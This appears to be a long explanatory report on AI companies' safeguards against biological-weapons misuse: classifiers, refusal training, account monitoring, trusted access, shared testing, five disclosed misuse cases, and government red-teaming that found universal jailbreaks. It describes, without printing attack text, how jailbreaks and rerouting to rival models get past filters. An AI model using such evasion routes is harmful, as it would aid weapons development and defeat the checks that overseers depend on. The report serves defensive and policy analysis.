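# Single-developer and shared safeguards against biological misuse of AI

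## What safeguards against biological misuse are and what it means to share them

Safeguards against biological misuse are measures AI developers take to stop people using their models to make biological weapons. They include training models to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, monitoring accounts, banning users, and limiting who may use the most capable versions. One company can build and run all of these alone, but rival companies, government institutes, national laboratories and outside biologists sometimes do part of the work. A safeguard is shared when more than one organisation supplies the information, the tool, the testing or the enforcement. Sharing can strengthen protection or spread one company's mistakes to the rest, depending largely on which of these the organisations share.

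### Why developers single out biology

By September 2025, every safety framework from a leading AI company referred to biological risk, even though general-purpose chatbots also expose their developers to problems such as fraud, malware and influence operations. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes this attention to the scale of the possible harm and to falling barriers. Unlike weapons with local effects, a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory supplies have lowered material barriers that used to protect the public incidentally. Know-how therefore makes up more of the remaining barrier, and a language model can provide it. Within a year, Anthropic's Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting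 virology experiments. The company still places the danger among low-probability, high-impact scenarios.

A model's test score does not directly measure how much it would help a person in a laboratory. Researchers call that help uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy, it conceded that the evidence on uplift remains ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before the laboratory studies finish. The company had switched on its stricter biological protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger, which is a lower bar than showing that the danger exists. It also admitted that a developer unsure of the danger has a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

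A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what general route, and where AI could help them, so it determines what a safeguard has to withstand. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with a basic technical education obtain a known kind of weapon. In the second, an expert-backed team with moderate resources produces a new one that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The company's strongest models have reached the lower of these two thresholds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare expertise needed to make a new one. Anthropic decided that the next version, released in November, did not cross the higher threshold either. In *Fable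 and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision but wanted to know what test result would have crossed the threshold.

### The layers of protection

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit through which leading AI companies develop safety practices and share information. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, published in July 2025, sorts the available measures into five groups by function. The groups roughly follow the life of a model, from its training data to the world outside the company.

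Developers can begin protecting against misuse before training by filtering material on weapons out of the data, so that the model never learns it. They can also try to remove particular knowledge after training, which they call unlearning. The Forum groups these methods under the name capability limitation. They are difficult to apply because the same knowledge is useful for vaccine research, and because a model can piece together what was removed from the harmless material that remains. Unlearning also tends to be shallow, and others may be able to reverse it with fairly modest effort.

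The next safeguard is behavioural alignment, which includes refusal training. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines dangerous requests. This changes only the model's behaviour and leaves its knowledge in place. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what it should refuse, can still draw that knowledge out. The most serious kind is the universal jailbreak, a reusable way to get answers to many prohibited questions.

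Developers place systems around the model to detect misuse and intervene. A classifier is a separate model that screens users' questions or the main model's answers and flags or blocks harmful content. Classifiers add delay and sometimes block legitimate science. Developers can also monitor an account over time, which is slower but can identify a user whose questions each looked innocent on their own. Anthropic says this monitoring helps its staff decide whether and when to act against a user, and the most straightforward action is to close the account.

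Access control determines who can use which models and capabilities. A developer may release a model in stages, block users in countries under sanctions, or ask for proof of identity. With trusted access, vetted users receive capabilities that the developer blocks for the general public. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Everyone can use it as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations can apply to use it as Mythos.

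The last group consists of safeguards run by organisations other than AI developers. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, laboratories can vet their staff, and governments can control exports. AI developers can support these efforts with threat intelligence and better screening software. These safeguards matter most when a model has already output dangerous information, or when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it beyond the developer's control.

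The Frontier Model Forum also recorded which technical measures its members' published safety frameworks mentioned in mid-2025:

| Group | Where it acts | In every member's framework | In some frameworks | Experimental or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | The model itself | None | Data filtering, unlearning | Narrow specialist models, deliberate false knowledge |
| Behavioural alignment | The model itself | Refusal training | Training on AI-generated feedback | Adversarial training |
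| Detection and intervention | The system around the model | Automated monitoring of inputs and outputs | Custom-trained classifiers, long-term abuse monitoring | Access that depends on context, covert slowing of suspect users |
| Access control | The system around the model | None | Staged release, sanctions screening | Identity verification, limits on links to specialist biology tools |

Only refusal training and automated monitoring appeared in every framework. Identity checks were classed as experimental then but are now part of a working product, as the vetting for Mythos shows. A mention in a framework is not evidence that a measure works. The Forum declined to recommend any combination of safeguards because researchers are still learning how to measure how well safeguards resist new attacks.

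It also left out the work of protecting the safeguards themselves. Anthropic's policy lists this work as red-teaming (authorised attempts to make a safeguard fail, so that the company can repair it), rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and intelligence on real attackers. Outsiders can help with this work even where a single company owns and runs every layer.

### Four things organisations can share

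The least demanding way to share safeguards is to exchange information about threats and flaws. The member companies of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement to do this in March 2025, and the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* gives its scope as vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Governments can add knowledge that companies lack about what hostile groups plan and intend. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes this continuous exchange in several directions from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a designated authority that something has gone wrong. The FMF (2026) warned that a scheme that tries to do both may be too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight.

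Sharing tools, such as classifiers, sets of test questions and monitoring software, is a larger commitment. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it aims to develop safeguard practices, reduce their cost and then export them to other developers. It counts its published classifier research as a step in that direction. Some other companies have since built similar biological classifiers. A developer that receives only a published method must still train, tune and pay for its own filter, so a weak developer gains less from a paper than from a working filter.

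In shared testing, people who did not build a safeguard help to test it. Anthropic reports that two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested its models before release. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic reached its verdict on Mythos 5.1, recommends that the company develop new biological tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. Common tests would also make models easier to compare. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes it hard to tell whose model is riskier. GovAI adds that outsiders see little of how companies monitor and respond to biological findings, and that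 trusted access programmes receive less consistent scrutiny than ordinary releases.

Enforcement against users is the hardest safeguard to share, because it affects named people and paying customers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and states that it passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". A partner that receives this intelligence must still decide for itself what to do about the account. A common blocklist would go much further, because a ban at one company would take effect at the others.

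### The arguments for sharing and for working alone

No company employs everyone it needs to guard against biological misuse. A developer knows its own model, security services know who is looking for weapons, and experienced biologists know which obstacles would actually hinder an attacker. Cooperation puts these people in contact. It can also speed up repairs, because when one team finds a flaw and tells the others, they can fix it before an attacker finds it too.

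Someone who wants prohibited help can turn to a model with weaker safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum noted that protections built for one company's products may become obsolete once others train models of similar ability with no safeguards. Anthropic makes a related argument in its policy, saying that the overall danger depends on many developers and that, if careful ones paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic used this argument to explain why it dropped its earlier commitment to bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. One can accept the point about weak developers without accepting that it justified dropping the commitment.

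Cost may eventually give developers another reason to share safeguards. Anthropic reported that it could introduce its current biological safeguards alone and at reasonable expense, but that protections for much more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Its main example is preventing the most capable state attackers from stealing model files, for which a company would probably need help from the national security community. This example doesn't show that biological filters will also require collective action.

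A single developer, however, can act quickly because it can adjust its own filter without a rival's consent. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% because too many were false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Responsibility is also clearer, since everyone knows whose filter failed and who has to fix it. Finally, a classifier tuned to one model, its products and its users may work less well elsewhere.

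Secrecy is the most awkward consideration, because in biology a description of a weakness can be an information hazard, meaning information that could help someone do harm if it spread. Each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary three-tier scheme for disclosing the results of biological tests, in which some are public, some go only to trusted experts, and some stay private. The scheme also takes account of attention hazards, where publicity points people towards a dangerous idea. Sharing raises commercial and legal concerns too, and *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* states that the Forum's exchanges protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether a safeguard works, and a company can use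 it to hide a poor result as easily as a dangerous one.

The remaining argument for working alone is that developers will build different safeguards, so a flaw in one is less likely to affect them all. This applies mainly to shared tools. Two companies can share reports of flaws, or use the same outside testers, and still run quite different filters.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and a single determined attempt to get prohibited help succeeds with probability 2% at the best-protected developer, 10% at the next and 40% at the worst. These figures are invented. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries each model once will fail at all three with probability 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 0.53, so the chance of getting help from at least one is about 47%.

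| Situation | Chance at each model | Chance of success somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2%, 10%, 40% | 47.1% |
| Best developer halves its figure | 1%, 10%, 40% | 46.5% |
| Worst developer improves to 10% | 2%, 10%, 10% | 20.6% |
| A fourth model has no working safeguard | 2%, 10%, 40%, 100% | 100% |

Halving the best developer's figure might take its engineers a year of hard work but would barely change the total, and even a perfect safeguard there would leave it at 46%. Bringing the worst developer up to the standard of the middle one would cut the total by more than half. The fourth model cancels these gains, and no improvement at the other three can bring the total back down.

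This is the strongest argument for helping developers with weak safeguards, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The first one to question is that all the models are equally capable. A poorly protected model may also be less capable, in which case an attacker gains less by getting past its safeguards. Getting past them here also means only obtaining an answer, and an attacker who has an answer is still a long way from having a weapon.

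The example also assumes that the attacker tries each model only once and learns nothing from failure. Real attackers can try again, and fifty independent attempts at the 2% model alone would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a reason to value account monitoring and bans, which limit the number of attempts, and enforcement across companies, since a banned user can otherwise switch to a competitor.

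Independence, the remaining assumption, needs a closer look, because similarity between safeguards works in opposite directions inside one system and across several.

### When protections fail together

Inside one system, an attacker has to get past every layer. If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together in 1% of cases. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, both fail in 10% of cases and the second layer adds no protection. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when one flaw defeats several protections at once because they are built alike. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the calculation to ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases if their failures are perfectly correlated.

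Most real systems fall somewhere between, and *SAGE (2026)*, a proposed design for layered AI guardrails, gives a bound for that middle ground. Let γ be the highest probability of some event that weakens all the layers together, and let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the highest rates at which the layers miss when no such event occurs and their misses are independent. Then

P(all layers miss) ≤ γ + ε₁ × ε₂ × …

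If, for illustration, two layers each fail 10% of the time and a common cause defeats every layer 3% of the time, the bound on the chance that all layers fail is about 4%. Adding layers shrinks the product of their failure rates towards zero, but the bound never falls below 3%. Lowering it further requires making the common cause rarer, which is the formal reason for using different suppliers, training data and kinds of detector.

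Systems built by separate teams can still fail in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* describes that experiment and recent repeats using AI-written code. In one repeat, covering twelve models and 224 problems, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in filters. Two AI judges of software agents' actions each missed 10.5% of the dangerous ones, and together they missed 5.2%, when 1.1% would be expected if their errors were independent. A fixed rule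 filter paired with one judge came close to the result expected from independent errors.

None of these measurements concerns biology, and Yang's did not include an attacker who adapted to the filters. Even so, they show that it is unsafe to multiply the failure rates of separate layers without testing the layers together.

Across developers, by contrast, independent failures help an attacker, who needs only one success. Suppose three developers each have a filter that lets 2% of attempts through. If the filters fail independently, someone who tries all three succeeds about 6% of the time. If all three run the same filter and it fails on the same inputs, trying the second and third models doesn't raise the attacker's chance above 2%. In the earlier example, giving the best developer's filter to the other two would cut the attacker's chance from 47% to 2%, provided it worked as well on their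 systems as on its original one.

However, one discovered flaw in the shared filter opens all three models. An attacker who needs only one model gains little from this, so the harm comes mostly from two other effects. Legitimate users have no unaffected model to use while engineers repair the filter, and attackers have reason to put more effort into finding a flaw that works on every model. A single repair can also fix all three models, perhaps within hours, if the companies have agreed beforehand who makes it and who must install it. Without that agreement, sharing the filter would spread the flaw faster than the repair.

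Calling a safeguard "shared" therefore says little on its own. Anyone judging a real arrangement has to ask what the parties shared and with whom, what they measured, and what they kept secret. A flaw report that reaches only two well-defended companies does nothing for the developer at 40%. A lower success rate when the same attack is repeated shows that a repair held, whereas a count of flaws found shows only that testers were active. Some secrecy will always be legitimate in biology, and it limits how far outsiders can verify the rest.

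## Safeguards run by a single company

Anthropic writes the rules for its biological filters, trains the filters, monitors its users' accounts and decides which scientists get fuller access. Government institutes test the system and outsiders can earn rewards for finding flaws, but only the company can change it. Its record since May 2025 shows roughly what one developer can do with its own staff and data.

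### The decision of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its safety policy ranked protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale adapted from laboratory biosafety levels. The company activated ASL-3 for the first time with that release. The ASL-3 deployment measures stop the model from helping with certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The security measures make the model's files harder to steal, because a thief could run a stolen model without any filter.

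The most direct evidence came from trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic reports that people who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. The company calls such trials imperfect proxies, because a real attacker needs materials, practical skill and persistence as well as a plan.

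Laboratory evidence was much more limited. In a 2024 pilot, eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many biologists think. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the question. The decision therefore rested on written plans and test scores, which are reasonable grounds for a precaution but can't reliably show how much danger it removes.

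The protections have grown since. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists real-time classifiers, controls on who is exempt from them, a bounty programme, threat intelligence and security against theft. The controls on exemptions matter because some customers have good reason to ask for material that the classifiers block, and the classifiers offer no protection where the company has granted an exemption.

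### How the classifiers work

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because each one starts from a "constitution", a written set of rules that separates permitted content from prohibited content. The developers use these rules to produce training examples of both kinds, and they train a smaller model to tell them apart. The classifier checks both what users ask and what Claude answers, in real time. Checking the answers matters because an innocent-looking question can still lead to a dangerous reply. To change what is permitted or prohibited, the company rewrites the rules, produces new examples and retrains the classifier.

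Anthropic's researchers published their first full set of figures in *Constitutional Classifiers* in early 2025, a few months before ASL-3 came into force. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against a test version of Claude, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up paper published in January 2026, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. The newer design runs a lightweight check on every exchange and uses a more compute-intensive classifier only when something looks suspicious, which reduced the added compute to about a fortieth of what a baseline classifier needs.

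In a million ordinary requests, 0.38% is 3,800 extra refusals and 0.05% is 500. Most of those requests have nothing to do with biology, so a working biologist probably sees a much higher rate than either average suggests. The 4.4% figure covers a fixed set of attempts against a test system, not a persistent attacker who adapts.

### From a narrow filter to a broad one

In September 2025 the classifiers covered only the Claude Opus 4 family, and Anthropic said they blocked a narrow class of harmful information. In 2026, by contrast, the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's own assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift, and the company did not yet have a filter precise enough to separate dangerous requests from useful ones.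 Waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for all customers, including the many who never ask about biology.

When the system blocks a request to Fable, it passes the request to a less capable model to answer, rather than refusing it. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Users noticed it often. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered it.

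The August 2026 update that cut these fallbacks by about 85% took several weeks. Staff rewrote the constitution to exempt harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained and retested the classifier. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork benefited most. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, and Anthropic concedes that Fable is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

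The 85% fall comes from Anthropic's own testing and is measured against a filter that blocked nearly everything. It doesn't measure how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes, or how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. The company checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, meaning research that could serve either medicine or weapons. That is somewhat reassuring, but "generally" doesn't specify how often. An outsider cannot tell from the announcement whether the gain in convenience reduced protection.

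The two later versions kept this arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 again lists additional biology safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz, who read the November system card for version 5.2, reports that Mythos still differs from Fable only in its more permissive safeguards.

The November card also reports a trial with expert teams, which is relevant to whether these safeguards still match the model. Of 32 participants across two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the less capable Opus 5.5. However, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes the model as a poor judge of which ideas are new or important. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's verdict that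 the model stays below the higher threshold, but doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If the method missed one, the company would keep running filters designed for a weaker model.

### Five cases of biological misuse

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It stressed that the users are working scientists and said it does not assert that they intended harm. None of the scientists used Fable or Mythos.

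| Case | What Anthropic found | What the biology classifier did | Whom Anthropic says it told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous, sent through a platform with dozens of scientific users | Blocked the requests | Affected AI labs and government authorities |
| 2 | Several weeks of planning for research on bird flu | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models | General statement only |
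| 3 | A grant application for research on another group of viruses, drafted in about an hour | Did not block it | General statement only |
| 4 | Computer-based research on venoms | Largely did not intervene | General statement only |
| 5 | Computer-based research on toxins for a national programme | Largely did not intervene | General statement only |

The first case began in May 2026 with a classifier alert. The classifier had blocked every exchange, but staff kept investigating because the application described the research as civilian, while a military institute was to carry it out. They traced the request to a platform that gave scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The company banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and informed the affected AI labs and government authorities. The operator returned within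 days. Anthropic later found that the platform was using other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, and that the research had continued.

In the bird flu case, the filter limited the damage but did not stop the work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two older models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. The third case reflects worse on the company because the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire application. The classifier allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

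Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases because their users were in unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work from a supported country would not have broken that rule, and the classifier would not have stopped the work either. The company says the classifier works this way by design, since it was built to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, whereas these researchers were experts working on new compounds with plausible medical uses.

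Anthropic states in general terms that it shared intelligence where appropriate, but it mentions telling outsiders about only the first of the five biological cases. It is more specific about a case in the same report involving fraudulent dating apps, where it states that it gave details to other AI labs, Apple and Google. Outsiders may have been told about the other four biological cases, but the public cannot tell. Even for the first case, Anthropic does not name the recipients or report what they did with the information.

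Anthropic reads the cases as evidence that its classifiers robustly guard the areas they cover, while a growing range of valuable and possibly dangerous work falls outside those areas. The second claim is well supported, but the first rests on attempts that the company noticed, which cannot show how many others went undetected. For context, a separate search through 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

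### Trusted access

A filter cannot determine a user's intentions from a technical question. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described the problem as "incredibly nuanced," according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher may need the same answer, so a classifier that processes only the text must refuse both or help both. Trusted access avoids this problem by vetting the person or institution first.

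Anthropic offers the same model with different filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs life scientists to the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens, so only the vetting keeps unapproved customers out.

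OpenAI instead offers a separate model for biology, GPT-Rosalind, which it introduced in April 2026 as a preview for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that, to get access, an organisation had to be working to improve human health, conduct legitimate research, and maintain strong security and governance controls. On 11 September OpenAI ended the preview and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

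Rosalind Biodefense adds a subsidy to this vetting. OpenAI pays for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind in defensive work such as detecting outbreaks early, modelling epidemics and developing treatments. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening systems for DNA orders, among the first participants. OpenAI is also extending access to selected US government and allied partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development. The reasoning is that a model too risky to release to everyone may still do more good than harm if defenders get it first. That seems right for a group that screens DNA orders, but the benefit depends on each approved organisation controlling its own staff and passwords, which OpenAI can require but cannot fully observe.

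Each company handles its own applications. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions work with government institutes, a national laboratory and the Frontier Model Forum, but doesn't describe a shared list of approved users or any exchange of vetting decisions with a rival. Anthropic calls the steps its competitors have taken "analogous", which suggests that the programmes are similar but separate. Neither company has publicly described a shared vetting scheme, though one could exist.

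Because each company vets applicants separately, a laboratory that wants both models must prove its legitimacy twice. An applicant whom one company rejects on good grounds can also apply to the other without the rejection being known. A common scheme would fix both problems, but a wrongful rejection would then deny a scientist access to every participating company's models. Companies could limit this harm by sharing the evidence that an institution is genuine while each making its own final decision.

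### What one company can and cannot see

A developer's main advantage is that it can see its own traffic. A single message in the bird flu case might have looked like routine virology, but Anthropic could read weeks of messages together and recognise a research programme. It could also connect accounts, as it did with the platform in the first case. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* adds that the team also gets leads from outside the company, through intelligence partners and public sources.

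This view depends on keeping records. Anthropic now considers it necessary to retain data to offer advanced biology safely, and Mowshowitz notes that Fable users must let the company keep their data for 30 days. Customers with confidential research may reasonably dislike that. Records also don't always identify the person using an account. In the third case, the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

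A company can also close an account the same day, and in principle it can tighten a filter just as fast, but doing either well takes longer. The August revision of Fable's classifier took weeks because a hasty change could have let dangerous requests through. The bans in May kept the platform's operator away for only days.

Once a user moves to a rival's service, the first company can no longer see what they do. When Claude refused a request, the platform in the first case routinely sent it to a competitor's service, so better filters at Anthropic would have sent more requests there. Only that competitor could block them or read the answers, and it had no reason to connect them with an investigation at Anthropic until someone told it. Anthropic's warning to other labs was the only step it took in May 2026 that could have closed this route, and the warning's effect is unknown.

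Companies also lack secret intelligence about who is building weapons. To explain its caution, Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's public 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical programmes. Knowing whether a particular institute belongs to one of these programmes would help far more. A security service might know that but lack the drafts and progress reports that scientists paste into a chatbot. Anthropic itself argues that AI providers will keep gaining insight into real-world research that governments do not have.

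A company has even more trouble seeing its own mistakes, because the people who choose the tests usually share the assumptions of those who built the safeguards. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* found that the newest automated test for Anthropic's higher biological threshold dated from May 2026, so the company had apparently added none since then when it released Mythos 5.1 in September. After the five cases became public, Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens (2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*) that the public needs to know that the most powerful models undergo review for national security risks.

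Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, objects that companies still largely decide for themselves what their safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) proposes agreeing on warning signs in advance and tying each to a specific response. One sign is evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve a laboratory problem that previously required an expert. To detect this, Panjabi wants independent evaluators to red-team models before release, instead of relying on companies' voluntary disclosures.

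## Government institutes testing company safeguards

Independent evaluators of the kind Panjabi wants already test some models, but only because the companies agree. The UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have done so for several years. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how these government bodies had attacked its safeguards and what it fixed afterwards.

### From single tests to continuous access

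Government institutes at first timed their tests to individual model releases. The British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published their evaluation in November 2024. A month later they published a similar pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1, according to UK AISI's list of publications. When a test is tied to a launch, the company may learn of a flaw with little time left to fix it, and the testers may never check the fix.

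OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI and OpenAI moved to continuous red-teaming of the company's biological safeguards in May 2025. This work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent (a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer) in July and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar change, from consultations to ongoing work in which both institutes tested several versions of the company's constitutional classifiers, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release.

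Both companies gave the testers much more than a customer gets:

| Kind of access | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to UK AISI and CAISI | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Several early classifier versions, then the latest systems | Finding flaws before the public can |
| Models with guardrails removed | Yes | A range from unprotected to fully protected | Comparing an answer obtained past the safeguards with what the bare model would give |
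| Internal rules | Policy guidance on biological misuse | Detailed content policy, design documents, known flaws | Going straight to the likely weak points |
| Signals from inside the filter | The written reasoning of the monitoring models | Classifier scores in real time | Seeing why an attempt failed |
| Enforcement switched off | Account bans and some other protections | Not mentioned | Repeated attempts, and tests of one layer at a time |

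UK AISI confirmed the outline of this in its own short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The statement credits both companies with providing the in-depth access the work needed, including tools and safeguard details that are not public.

Giving government institutes this kind of access takes a lot of work. OpenAI built custom configurations for the tests and changed them as results came in. The access is also risky, because an unprotected model and a list of known flaws would be very useful to an attacker. A company can reasonably give them only to a few organisations it trusts to keep them secure.

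### Probe, repair, retest

UK AISI's team combined biosecurity specialists with people skilled at attacking AI systems. They searched a prototype for universal jailbreaks and reported what they found. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguard, and the team attacked it again. The team and OpenAI met roughly once a week, and the testers dealt directly with OpenAI's technical staff.

Over those months UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers. OpenAI found it especially useful that UK AISI tested the whole product as well as its parts, because this exposed configuration faults that left some content unchecked. A test of the classifier alone could easily have missed these faults, because the unchecked content never reached it.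 OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against a collection of the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, which helped it check its repairs.

The government testers found a range of flaws in Anthropic's classifiers, both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured the architecture of its safeguards because it judged that the attack exposed a whole class of vulnerability. Similar attacks can still work after a patch stops the reported one. A redesign can remove their shared cause, but it takes more work and may introduce new faults, so it needs another round of testing, which is easier to arrange with testers who already know the system. At critical times, Anthropic and the institutes were in contact every day.

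OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full moderation system "substantially strengthened" by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks late in the process, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably detect anyone developing such an attack and that the company would eventually ban them.

That conclusion is reasonable for someone with one account, but weaker for an organised group. The platform operator showed this by returning within days of Anthropic's bans in May 2026. In a hypothetical case where developing an attack sets off 300 flags and the company bans an account after 30, a single user would fail, but a group with ten accounts might finish. The protection would then depend on how well the company can connect those accounts.

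Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI published a success rate for the biological attacks, before or after the repairs. The only success rate on OpenAI's page, roughly 50%, is for CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent and does not measure how well the biological safeguards worked. CAISI examined the agent's security in July 2025 and found two new flaws. Its complete attack could have let an attacker control the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also connects the figure to the takeover of another user's agent.

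### Why insider access distorts the results

Testers who can read the monitor's reasoning or the classifier's score learn how close a blocked attempt came to succeeding and what led to its detection, while customers learn only that their request was blocked. If the company also turns off bans, testers can keep working after hundreds of failed attempts. They therefore produce more findings each week, which is useful to a company while it can still change the design.

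A success rate measured under these conditions would overstate the danger from one person with an ordinary account. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder for a malicious user to reach.

Government testing could also understate the danger from the public as a whole. A government team has a few members and a few months, whereas a popular product is open to millions of people for as long as the company offers it. Some of them may try things that the specialists did not consider. Anthropic similarly says that its bounty programmes bring in many varied reports from a wide pool of people, while expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws.

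Testers would need ordinary accounts with enforcement switched on, and about as much skill as the attacker in the threat model, to estimate the practical risk. Neither company reported results from a government test of that kind. The 2025 work is good evidence that outsiders found real faults and that the companies fixed them, but it cannot show how likely an attack was to succeed at any point.

### How much effort the safeguards withstand

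UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests, rather than a success rate. The expert needed 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for another released six months later. The expert jailbroke the earlier model using a publicly known vulnerability but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

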